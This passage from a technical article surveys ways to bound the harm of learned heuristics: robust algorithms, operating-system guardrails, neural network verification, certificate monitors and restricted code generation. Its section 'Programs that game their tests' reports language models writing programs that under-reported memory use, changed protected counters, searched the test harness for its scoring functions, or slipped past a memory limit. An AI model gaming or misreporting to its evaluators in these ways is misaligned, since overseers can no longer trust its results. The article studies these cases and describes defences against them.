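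An algorithm can have two good ratios and still perform poorly when a prediction is slightly wrong. Benomar and Perchet describe a rival algorithm from 2026 that switches to round-robin as soon as one predicted job length turns out to be wrong, however small the error. Real predictions of job lengths are never exact, so in practice it would perform like round-robin. Benomar and Perchet's own algorithm uses only the predicted order of the jobs, which can be right even if every predicted length is slightly wrong.

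The trade-off also depends on which inputs the guarantee has to cover. *Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Progress Bars* (2025) shows that the trade-off almost disappears when there are many jobs and none is too large. Consistency then approaches 1 while robustness approaches 2, the best ratio possible without predictions.

### Buying electricity

Large electricity customers, such as factories and data centres, may pay for the energy they use plus a charge based on their highest demand in the billing period. Buying a lot while the price is low reduces the energy cost but raises the peak charge, which the customer cannot lower later. Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading*, study a buyer who needs a fixed amount of electricity by a deadline and has a prediction of the best purchases.

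Bibbens and colleagues show that averaging the predicted purchases with those of a cautious plan, a simple way to hedge, gives poor protection. If the prediction is to buy everything at once, the buyer still makes half of that purchase and pays the peak charge on it. Their algorithm instead adds up what the predicted purchases have cost so far, including the peak charge, and follows the prediction only while the total stays within a budget.

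They tested the algorithm on past prices from four US grids and based the predictions on day-ahead market prices. The versions that used predictions cost about 20% more than the optimum on average. Following the advice blindly did about as well, because the day-ahead prices were good predictions. Hedging helped when the team deliberately corrupted the advice. The cost of following it blindly then rose in proportion to the corruption, while the new algorithm's cost rose more slowly.

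The proved caps are much looser than these results. With the settings in the main tests, the formulas cap the cautious plan at about 28 times the optimum, and a version that gives moderate weight to predictions at about 206 times. Even the worst buyer would pay at most 288 times the optimum, so a cap of 206 rules out very little. The theorem also assumes that the buyer knows the highest possible price. In the tests, the algorithm used a figure that 1% of real prices exceeded, so the cap did not strictly apply in every case.

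*Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) presents an algorithm that hedges by taking the most robust action still consistent with its prediction of what wear will cost. Benomar and Perchet's scheduler instead follows the prediction as far as robustness allows.

### Use in a commercial cloud

Microsoft has put an algorithm of this kind into production in Azure, its cloud service. Customers rent virtual machines, and Azure must place each one on a physical server. This is a form of bin packing in which items leave as well as arrive, so it helps to know how long each machine will stay. *Virtual Machine Allocation with Lifetime Predictions* describes placement algorithms that use predicted lifetimes and are provably robust to errors in them. Microsoft first had to upgrade its allocation service, which must respond within milliseconds, to let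 it consult a model for each decision. The paper reports that a robust version in production achieved the efficiency gains predicted by simulations.

### Guardrails in an operating system

Proving a cap on losses requires a mathematical model of the problem, and for many learned policies nobody has a good one. An alternative is to monitor performance and intervene when it becomes poor. Saxena and colleagues propose this for operating systems, which divide processor time, memory and storage among programs. Each of their "guardrails" pairs a property that should hold with an action to take if it does not. A developer writes both in a few lines of code, and the framework is meant to turn them into a monitor inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The monitor checks the property at regular intervals or whenever a particular function runs.

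They list six properties that developers might want to check.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution inputs | The inputs still resemble the training data | The range of each input matches the range in training |
| Robust decisions | Similar inputs lead to similar outputs | A congestion controller does not overreact to noisy measurements |
| Outputs within bounds | Every decision is legal | A policy never allocates more memory than is available |
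| Decision quality | Performance is good enough | A caching rule does better than deleting items at random |
| Decision overhead | The model saves more time than it uses | A prediction takes less time than the delay it avoids |
| Fairness and liveness | The system's general goals still hold | No program that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds |

The monitor can respond in four ways: it can log the problem, replace the learned policy with a trusted one, have the model retrained on newer data, or lower the priority of other tasks to free resources. Replacement is often easy in an operating system because most conventional policies need little history and can start immediately. Retraining takes longer, and a malicious program might trigger it repeatedly.

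Saxena and colleagues tested the idea on LinnOS, which is used in storage systems that keep copies of data on several drives. LinnOS uses a neural network to predict whether a drive will complete a request quickly, based on recent delays and the number of requests waiting. If the network predicts a slow response, the system withdraws the request and sends it to another drive. The serious error is a "false submit", in which the network predicts a fast response but the drive is slow.

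The guardrail checked once a second whether false submits exceeded 5%. If they did, it turned the network off and the kernel went back to its default policy. The guardrail's code contains no rule for turning the network back on. In the test, false submits passed the threshold partway through the run, and average delays after the switch were lower than in a run without the guardrail. Saxena and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary.

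This guardrail limits losses less strictly than a robustness ratio does. On a server handling 100,000 requests a second, a network that fails completely just after a check can misclassify up to 100,000 requests before the next check. And if false submits stay at 4.9%, the guardrail never acts, even if the default policy would do better. A property that compares the network directly with the default policy would catch the second problem, but the monitor would have to estimate how the default policy would have performed without running it.

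Guardrails can also interfere with each other. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another, leaving the system alternating between them. For instance, a guardrail that lowers one program's priority to free memory might make that program wait too long for the processor.

### Keeping the classical controller underneath

Orca, a learned congestion controller, runs a conventional method all the time instead of holding it in reserve. Cubic, the default congestion controller in Linux, reacts to network conditions on a fine time scale, while a learned model adjusts Cubic's behaviour less often. According to Saxena and colleagues, this lets Orca keep some of Cubic's advantages, such as predictable behaviour and a tendency to settle at a steady sending rate. Running the model less often also reduces computation.

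This arrangement has no cap like the one for ski rental, because a bad adjustment can still make Cubic send too fast or too slowly until the next adjustment. Saxena and colleagues add that the design is specific to congestion control and does not carry over to other learned policies. REGUARD's corrective rules work with several controllers, but they do not cap losses either.

### What the caps leave out

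A robustness ratio limits only one measure of performance. In the scheduling problem, that measure is the sum of all finishing times, and the optimal schedule runs the longest job last, however urgent it is. An algorithm could therefore match the optimum and still make an urgent job wait for hundreds of others. Preventing this requires a different theorem, or a guardrail that limits how long any one job may wait.

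The ratio also excludes costs outside the mathematical problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that most of these theorems leave out the cost of training and running the predictor. Suppose the skier pays ten days' rent for a forecast and the season lasts one day. The total cost is 11 days' rent instead of 1, so the real ratio is 11, even though the rule has a cap of 3 and worked as intended.

Other assumptions are just as important. The ski-rental theorem assumes that the price of skis stays the same and they never wear out. Bibbens and colleagues assume that the buyer knows the deadline. They prove that if the buyer does not know it and prices can fall to zero, every algorithm's worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the number of buying periods. Designers must choose the trust parameter before they know how good the predictions will be, and changing it during operation requires a new proof.

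A monitor needs a signal that arrives in time. Zhao and colleagues note that it can limit only losses it can observe and actions it can reverse. A guardrail can turn LinnOS off within a second, but no monitor can undo a peak charge for electricity. Switching back to a classical caching rule may also cause many cache misses at first, because that rule would have kept different items.

SIGOPS's *LDOS*, an article by the guardrails team, describes a case in which delays made a robot's navigation fail completely. The navigation program worked well on its own, but when an object-detection program started on the same computer, the operating system missed the navigation program's deadlines. The scheduler was conventional, and the robot had ample computing power. A cap on average delay would not have prevented the failure, because the navigation program needed processor time before each deadline.

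## What can be proved about a neural network before deployment?

Checkers, fallbacks and robust algorithms limit the damage a learned model can do, but they treat the model as a black box. Because a trained network is a fixed formula, its developers can also try to prove, before deployment, that its output meets a property for every input in a region. This is called neural network verification.

### A network with two neurons

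Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A very small network of this kind is

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

Suppose x ranges from −1 to 2. The output is 0 when x is negative, rises to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that, so its true range is 0 to 1. Nobody can plot a network with hundreds of inputs, so a verifier has to calculate limits on the output instead.

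The simplest method is interval arithmetic. The first neuron's output, relu(x), lies between 0 and 2. The second neuron's input, x − 1, lies between −2 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These limits are correct but loose. The upper limit combines a first output of 2, which requires x = 2, with a second output of 0, which requires x ≤ 1.

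Splitting the range at x = 1 removes the problem:

- From −1 to 1, the second neuron always outputs 0 and the first outputs something between 0 and 1, so f lies between 0 and 1.
- From 1 to 2, both neurons pass on their inputs unchanged, so f = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Together, the two parts give the true range of 0 to 1. In the second part, the verifier has to keep the formulas and cancel x, because interval arithmetic alone would still give 0 to 2.

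### Exact encodings and bound propagation

An exact method turns the network into an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, called a mixed-integer program. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u·b
y ≤ z − l(1 − b)

where b is 0 or 1. If b = 1, the second and fourth lines force y to equal z. If b = 0, the first and third force it to be 0. A solver then looks for the input that makes f as large as possible, and for the small network it finds a maximum of exactly 1.

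The number of combinations makes this difficult. With 300 such neurons there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, ways to set the variables. A solver can dismiss many of them at once, but the work may still grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues note in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) that exact methods are usually practical only for moderately sized networks with linear constraints.

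Bound propagation is faster. It pushes guaranteed upper and lower limits through a network layer by layer. Interval arithmetic is its crudest form, and a method called CROWN improves on it by using straight lines as limits instead of single numbers. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u,

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. An upper limit on f needs the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second:

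f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − α(x − 1)

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 2 at x = 2, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 2/3, the terms in x cancel and the upper limit is 4/3 for every x. The best lower limit of this kind is −1/3, so the calculated range shrinks from [−1, 2] to [−1/3, 4/3]. A version called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

In practice, users run a verifier to check whether a particular property holds. The limit of 4/3 proves that f never exceeds 1.5. A quick search disproves the property "f never exceeds 0.9" by finding a counterexample at x = 1. The property "f never exceeds 1.2" is true, but the limit of 4/3 is too loose to prove it, so the verifier can only return "unknown".

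Branch and bound resolves such cases by splitting the problem and calculating limits for each part, much as an exact scheduling solver does. A version called β-CROWN splits on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. Given unlimited time, it always either proves the property of a ReLU network or finds a counterexample, but the number of parts can grow exponentially. Another extension, GenBaB, splits on other functions, including the squares and products in power grid equations.

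### From ACAS Xu to today's tools

The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in very large tables, which researchers proposed replacing with 45 small neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, passes them through 300 neurons in six layers, and scores five possible advisories. The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score.

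In 2017, researchers used a solver called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. Each property restricts the scores in one type of encounter. For example, if the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit. Reluplex proved some of the properties and found inputs that violated others. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The networks have since become a standard test, with 186 combinations of network and property, each with a time limit of 116 seconds.

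Tools have improved a great deal since then, as the annual VNN-COMP competition shows. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 groups of problems. α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised bound propagation with branch and bound, won that year and again in 2026, when 13 tools competed on 30 groups of problems. In the main track in 2026, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (about 94%), either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92%. Its developers had an AI coding agent write it over two months.

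SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses optimised CROWN bounds but never splits a problem, solved 46%. Part of the difference arises because it produced no results for some groups of problems, but much of the rest comes from branch and bound.

The problems vary greatly in size.

| Problem | Parameters in the network | Inputs | What the tool must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | The controller steadily approaches its target |
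| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The scores obey a rule in a given type of encounter |
| AC optimal power flow | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Small changes in demand cause no large violation of the grid's limits |
| Learned components of computer systems | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | The error is bounded, or a larger input gives a larger output |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | Changing certain pixels slightly does not change the answer |

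The group for computer systems includes five networks that choose the picture quality of streamed video, which is also Pensieve's task.

A solve rate of 94% does not mean that a verifier has a 94% chance of reaching an answer on a new network. The people who propose the problems choose the input ranges and time limits, and several of them remove problems that are too easy. Harder problems are easy to find. When one team ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 image problems, 5% remained undecided overall, and 14% did for one network, even though the team had trained its networks specifically to be verifiable. Such training also has a drawback. The network with the highest certified accuracy classified 83.5% of images correctly, but the tool could prove only 66% safe against tiny changes to the pixels.

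### Certified ceilings for power grids

Giraud and colleagues studied a problem closer to real operations. They trained neural networks to solve AC optimal power flow on four test grids with 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They calculated the worst violation of the grid's limits that each network could produce when every load is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

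One study compared two designs. In the first, a power network predicts the output and voltage of each generator. A conventional power-flow solver then works out the voltages and flows in the rest of the grid, which guarantees that supply matches demand. In the second, a voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas give everything else.

| | Power network | Voltage network |
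|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over a conventional optimiser | 40–140 times | 6,780–60,397 times |
| Supply matches demand at every bus | Yes, if the power-flow solver succeeds | Only approximately |
| Quantities with a certified ceiling | Generator power and generator voltage | All generator outputs, voltages and line flows |

The power-flow solver makes the power network slower and limits what anyone can prove about it. The solver repeats its calculation until the answer settles, so there is no fixed formula through which to propagate bounds. In tests, the power network for the 300-bus grid overloaded lines, and the method can't put an upper limit on those overloads.

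Each design came in two versions. Ordinary training penalized violations on the training examples. Verification-aware training also penalized the worst violation that CROWN could not rule out anywhere in the range of demand. For the voltage network on the largest grid, this raised the training time from about 20 hours to 28.

After training, the team used the full α,β-CROWN tool to find an upper bound on each kind of violation. The tool can only check whether a violation ever exceeds a given threshold, so they used binary search to find the lowest threshold it could prove was never exceeded. They allowed 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 for the larger ones. When time ran out, they kept the lowest bound proved so far.

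The results are in "per unit", which means as a multiple of a reference value. For voltage, the reference is the nominal voltage, so 0.35 per unit is 35% of nominal. For power it is a fixed amount, often 100 megawatts in test grids. These are the results for the voltage network on the 793-bus grid:

| | Ordinary training | Verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Worst generator-power violation in 5,000 tests | 0.75 | 0.76 |
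| Certified ceiling on generator-power violations | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Worst voltage violation in 5,000 tests | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Certified ceiling on voltage violations | 53.0 | 0.35 |
| Average match with active power demand at each load | 89.5% | 84.9% |

A certified ceiling is a proven upper limit on the size of a violation, and the true worst case may be far smaller. With a reference of 100 megawatts, a violation of 3,820 per unit would be 382,000 megawatts, about 29 times the nominal demand of the whole grid. The proof could not rule out a violation this large, but that does not mean the network would ever call for this much power. For the network with verification-aware training, the true worst case lies between 0.76 and 4.66 per unit, or between 76 and 466 megawatts.

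Verification-aware training made the network much easier to bound, but there is little sign that it made the network safer. On this grid, the worst generator violation in the tests stayed about the same, while the worst voltage violation and the match with demand both became worse. Giraud and colleagues nevertheless interpret the reduced upper bounds as evidence that the network has learned the feasible solutions more precisely.

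Part of the gap between tests and ceilings comes from the equations. Power is the product of voltage and current, and CROWN has to enclose each product between flat surfaces. If both factors lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the surfaces are at most 0.02 apart at the midpoint. If both lie between 0 and 2, ranges ten times as wide, the distance there is 2, which is 100 times as large. So the training tightened the limits on voltages and currents first and on generator power later.

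The ceiling also depends on the range of demand it covers. It applies to every combination of loads within their limits, even those with neighbouring towns at opposite extremes, whereas the loads in the test data tended to rise and fall together. When Giraud and colleagues narrowed the range, the ceilings for the power networks fell almost to zero. Those for the voltage networks remained large even for extremely small ranges, which they attribute mainly to loose bounds. But real errors can also be large, because on a line with very low impedance, a voltage error of 0.01 per unit can produce a current error of about 50.

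The proven bound on voltage violations, 0.35 times nominal, is still too high for practical use. Operators usually keep voltages within 5–10% of nominal. If the upper limit is 1.1 times nominal, the proof does not rule out voltages as high as 1.45 times nominal, which could destroy equipment. Giraud and colleagues point out that software can clamp a generator's output to its limits, though other generators then have to make up the difference. Software cannot directly set voltages and line flows across the grid this way, so they need tighter guarantees.

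Some results on the smaller grids were stronger. On the 57-bus grid, verification-aware training lowered the ceiling for line overloads from 10.96 to zero, which proves that no demand in the range can make the voltage network's answer overload a line. Giraud and colleagues describe their work as the first to verify all operational constraints for networks of this size. This means that they found a ceiling for every constraint, not that they proved every answer feasible. Most answers would still need a check and perhaps a repair.

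### Following a controller over time

For a controller that acts repeatedly, verifying single outputs is not enough. Reachability analysis follows all the possible states of the system through time:

1. Start with a set containing every state in which the system might begin.
2. Calculate limits on the network's commands for all states in the set.
3. Use a model of the machine to calculate a set that contains every state it could reach before the next command.
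4. Repeat from the new set.

If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the period covered. But each set is slightly too large, and the excess carries over into the next step. If every step made the set 5% wider than necessary, after 100 steps it would be about 130 times as wide as it should be.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 control problems. In one problem, a car controlled by a neural network is following another at about 30 metres per second when the car in front brakes. All four tools proved in less than four seconds that the network keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds.

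Verifying a drone controller that has to climb to a set height was much harder. A tool called CORA proved the controller correct in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of each starting position and speed was a hundred times narrower. No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem, although the controller worked in simulations.

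Training can also make this kind of proof easier. For a robot that steers around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states at a time.

The controllers in these tests have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, making them much smaller than some networks that tools can verify in isolation. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach became much faster on several problems between 2025 and 2026, but that the other tools' speeds and the set of solved problems hardly changed.

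The results also depend on how the model represents the controller. In one problem, a network controls a pendulum by issuing a new command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that the network meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that updates its command continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails to meet the specification.

### Learned Lyapunov and barrier functions

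A reachability proof for five seconds does not cover what happens afterwards, but a Lyapunov function can prove that a controller is stable indefinitely. A Lyapunov function is a function of the system's state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step.

Suppose that a controller has to bring a number x to zero, and at each step it adds

u = ½relu(−x) − ½relu(x)

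If a controller halves the state x at every step, a suitable Lyapunov function is V(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x), the distance from the target at zero. V falls from |x| to |x|/2 at each step. The controller, the rule for the next state and V all consist of ReLUs and sums, so developers can join them into one larger network whose output is the change in V. An ordinary verifier can then try to prove that this output is negative for every state except the target.

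For complicated systems, nobody knows a suitable Lyapunov function V in advance, so researchers train a neural network to serve as one. They also train networks to serve as some barrier functions, and VNN-COMP includes both kinds. The barrier problems have two to six state variables, and tools must check the conditions over the model's whole state space rather than near a few examples. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a new method in α,β-CROWN can more than halve the time it takes to verify Lyapunov functions.

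As with runtime assurance, these proofs depend on the model of the machine. In the Lyapunov problems, even the drone's physics is modelled by a small neural network, trained to approximate the real equations, so that there are only ReLUs to analyse. A proof therefore applies to a drone that moves as the physics network predicts. To extend it to a real drone, engineers would also need a proved limit on that network's prediction error.

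If no such limit exists, operators can at least watch for signs that a certificate no longer holds. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical test for systems with random disturbances. Their barrier function B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold and B starts at 0.02, the chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most 2%.

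The monitor works like a gambler who bets that B will rise. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every step:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × change in B)

The monitor sets λ, the size of the bet, from recent changes in B before it measures the next one. If λ is 5 and B rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the score grows by 10%. If the certificate is valid, no bet raises the score on average. A theorem then guarantees that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm set at 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the run lasts.

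This limits false alarms but not missed dangers. Cao and colleagues stress that the monitor detects evidence against the certificate and does not predict accidents. A robot may head towards an unsafe state without triggering an alarm if its movements are still consistent with the certificate. The score also resets with each run, so 1,000 runs with a valid certificate could produce up to 50 false alarms on average.

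In tests with a robot policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements, an alarm triggered a predefined intervention, which reduced the number of unsafe runs. The monitoring took only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

### The limits of a proof

A verifier can prove only the properties that someone has specified. The ACAS Xu properties restrict individual advisories, so two aircraft that followed the advice might still collide even if every property held. Sasaki and colleagues include a related problem, VerticalCAS, that follows an encounter over time. One aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below it, and nine small networks advise the pilot. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically during the first ten seconds.

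When the first aircraft starts with a descent of 28.5 feet per second, the tools find violations. Even if it starts 133 feet above the other aircraft and immediately pulls up as hard as the model allows, the gap is only 97.5 feet after two seconds. No advice could have met the requirement, so these violations are not evidence about the networks. Breaking the rule also doesn't mean nearly colliding, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

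At a descent of 22.5 feet per second, the networks meet the requirement if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

For many learned heuristics, the hardest part is writing a useful specification. A requirement that a scheduler is never more than 10% worse than the best schedule, for example, involves the best schedule for every input, which is hard to calculate. The VNN-COMP problems for computer systems use simpler requirements, such as a bounded prediction error, but even these needed a compromise. A learned index, which predicts where a database stores a record, normally consists of several networks, and the first one selects which of the others to use. The tools could not easily handle this selection, so the proposers trained a single larger network for the tools to verify instead.

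A proof is also limited to the input region it specifies. A proof for loads between 60% and 100% of nominal does not cover a load of 105% or a grid that has lost a line. For image networks, the regions are often tiny. In one group of VNN-COMP problems, each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. If the region is a simple range, as in the grid study, software can check each input during operation and switch to a fallback when one falls outside the range, but nobody can do this for a region such as "all realistic photographs of a runway". Like a test record, a proof does not carry over to a retrained network.

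Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, not 1. A property that holds for the exact formula can therefore fail on the actual chip, especially when the output is very close to the permitted limit. Some tools, such as PyRAT, can account for rounding when they run on an ordinary processor.

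Rounding caused disputes even in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample, and both could count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample refutes a proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when a fixed version of a standard program runs the network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this rule makes borderline results reproducible but does not settle what would happen on other hardware.

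Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that prepares its counterexamples. Vibecheck, the tool written by an AI agent, had none. The organisers include problems with known answers and networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs.

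A stronger remedy is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate checker can confirm, as satisfiability solvers do. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues) reports that such proofs tend to be extremely large, which limits their use. In the longer term, the competition aims to require proofs from every tool.

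## Is a learned heuristic safer when it is readable code?

A neural network is hard to verify partly because its decisions depend on thousands or millions of numbers that mean nothing individually. If a language model writes the heuristic as a short program instead, engineers can read it, correct it and sometimes prove things about it. Borg, Google's job scheduler, includes such a program.

### Borg's scoring formula

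Every job needs some processing power and some memory. When a machine runs out of one, the rest of the other is stranded, because no further job can use it. To reduce this waste, Google turned to AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch that can rewrite whole programs. Starting from the rule that Borg already used, AlphaEvolve arrived at this one:

c = CPUs the job needs / CPUs free on the machine
m = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine
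score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The machine with the highest score gets the job. Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 CPUs, 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3 |
| 4 CPUs, 40 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8 |
| 20 CPUs, 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −(0.1 + 0.1 + 1 + 1) = −2.2 |

The machine with 20 CPUs and 40 GB of memory scores best. The one with 4 CPUs and 40 GB scores worst because the job would leave it with 36 GB of memory but only 2 CPUs to use it.

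Google DeepMind describes the resulting decisions as "effectively correct by construction". Borg first finds the machines that are available and able to run the job, and the formula only ranks those. A bad formula could therefore waste capacity but not send a job to a machine without room for it.

Google tested candidate formulas in a simulator of its data centres, using past records of jobs and machines. It then tested the best one on recent records that the search had not used. The formula did better than the existing rule, so Google introduced it across its data centres. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results. On average, the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the formula had been in production for over a year.

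Google preferred the formula to a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and engineers found it easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. But the evidence for its quality comes entirely from simulations and measurements. Google DeepMind offers no proof of how close the formula's packing comes to the best possible.

### What a reader can find out

The formula is short enough to analyse by hand. If two machines have the same ratio of free CPUs to free memory, the terms m/c and c/m are the same for both, so the formula always ranks the emptier machine higher.

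This preference can split free capacity so that a large job fits on no machine. Suppose two machines each have 4 CPUs and 8 GB free, and two jobs arrive that need 2 CPUs and 4 GB each. After the first job starts on one machine, that machine scores −4 for the second job and the other scores −3, so the second job goes to the other machine. A job that needs 4 CPUs and 8 GB then fits on neither, although that much is free in total. Best-fit would have put both small jobs on one machine and left the other free. Borg weighs other objectives alongside this score, so the example shows a weakness in the formula, not necessarily in Google's scheduler.

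A reader can also see that the term c/m would divide by zero if a job requested no memory (m = 0). The surrounding code may well prevent this, but a reviewer knows to check, and an engineer could fix the problem with one extra line, without the side effects of retraining a network.

Herrmann and Pallez found the weakness in FunSearch's bin-packing rule by reading its code, whereas finding the cases that the learned traffic solvers handle badly took a long automated search.

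Longer programs are harder to understand, even when every line is clear. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rules for choosing what to delete from a cache. One rule printed in the paper matched or beat all 14 established rules on the workload it was written for. It gives an item 20 points for each past request, subtracts its age divided by 300 and its size divided by 500, and subtracts another 40 points if the item is not on a list of recent deletions. The code doesn't explain why the age is divided by 300 and not 200, so a reviewer cannot tell whether that number will suit next month's requests.

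One line in the same program appears to compare a point in time (an item's last request) with a length of time (a typical age). A programmer would probably question that line. The tests gave no sign of a problem because they measured only how often the cache had the requested item.

### Programs that game their tests

A program can also do things that a scoring formula or a neural network cannot, such as overwriting memory or inspecting the software that tests it. Dwivedula and colleagues encountered this problem before they built Vulcan, their system for generating heuristics. They had placed few restrictions on a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, when they let it write caching rules for a simulator.

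In one experiment, the model wrote 50 rules in succession. Each rule had to report how many bytes of notes it kept about each item, so that the simulator could count them against the cache's capacity. Several rules, including the one with the best score, reported 16 bytes but used up to 40. If each item is 100 bytes and has 40 bytes of notes, a cache of a million bytes can hold 7,142 items, but the simulator allows 8,620 because it counts only 16 bytes of notes for each. The extra items raise the score without any improvement in the rule.

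In another experiment, an AI agent that could explore the simulator's code wrote ten rules. Four of them altered internal counters that a rule may read but must not change. One also had a "double-free" bug, which released the same piece of memory twice. The tests missed it because they only had the cache choose an item to delete, and the faulty code was for deleting a particular item on request. The false memory reports made a rule look better than it was, but the double-free could have corrupted data or crashed a server.

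*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a generated program got around a memory limit. The limit was undefined, which triggered an error, and the program caught the error and kept running.

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash, when asked for a cloud-scheduling algorithm, sometimes wrote a program that searched the running software for the test's own scoring functions. The program used them to score several answers and returned the best one. Genuine solutions reached about 0.01 on the test and cheating ones typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. Such a threshold misses cheating programs that score below it and would also discard a genuine solution that scored above it.

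Because the candidates are code, someone can at least inspect them for ways they exploit the test. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a second AI agent to read each program that passes the test. If the agent decides that a program exploits the test, the search stops using that program as a model for new ones. This makes exploits less likely to spread, but the agent can make mistakes.

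*Let the Barbarians In* recommends restricting what the language model may change. In its experiments, gaming was more frequent and subtler when models rewrote whole files than when they made limited edits.

Test quality is becoming a concern for many more organisations. In July 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Customers supply an existing algorithm and their goals, so the results will depend on how well they define those goals.

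### A language without dangerous instructions

In Vulcan, the language model writes only the function that makes the decision. This function either calculates a number, such as how many servers to run, or scores candidates, such as the items in a cache. Human developers write the code that carries out the decision. They also write the code that keeps records and supplies the function with averages, percentiles and other statistics on request.

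The function must be written in Anvil, the restricted language that rules out endless loops. Anvil also has no pointers, arrays or instructions for allocating memory, so a valid program cannot leak memory or make errors such as freeing the same memory twice. These guarantees hold only if the human-written functions that the program calls have none of these faults, but developers can check those functions once and reuse them for many heuristics.

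Restrictions can also make a heuristic nearly useless. When Dwivedula and colleagues let the model choose only among eight items preselected by FIFO, a rule that deletes the oldest item first, the result was at most 0.19% better than FIFO. Vulcan gives the model more freedom, and the team tested it on three tasks.

Vulcan did best at renting cloud computers. "Spot" machines are cheap, but the provider can take them back at any time, and each job has a deadline. In 21,600 simulated cases, Vulcan's rule saved an average of $7.12 per job compared with a simple greedy rule, about 4.9 times as much as the best hand-written rule saved and 1.7 times as much as a search without Vulcan's restrictions. In a harder version with a choice of regions, Vulcan saved about 7% less than the unrestricted search.

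Vulcan's cache rules beat all nine established methods in only two of 32 combinations of workload and cache settings, and ranked in the top three in 13. On one Twitter workload, the requested item was missing from the cache 35% of the time under Vulcan's rules, compared with 73% under SIEVE, a strong hand-written rule. But Vulcan's rules took about 13 times as long to run as FIFO, while SIEVE took 1.1 times as long.

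The third task was to decide which data to keep in a computer's fastest memory. A rule developed on an emulator using one program improved that program's performance by 14% on real hardware. It matched the best existing method on three other programs.

The code of the spot-machine rule shows that it treats cheap machines as scarce if they have been available less than 35% of the time. An operator can see from this that the rule will react slowly when machines that have been plentiful suddenly disappear. Anvil keeps the program running when that happens, but it does not limit the cost.

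### Designing against bad cases
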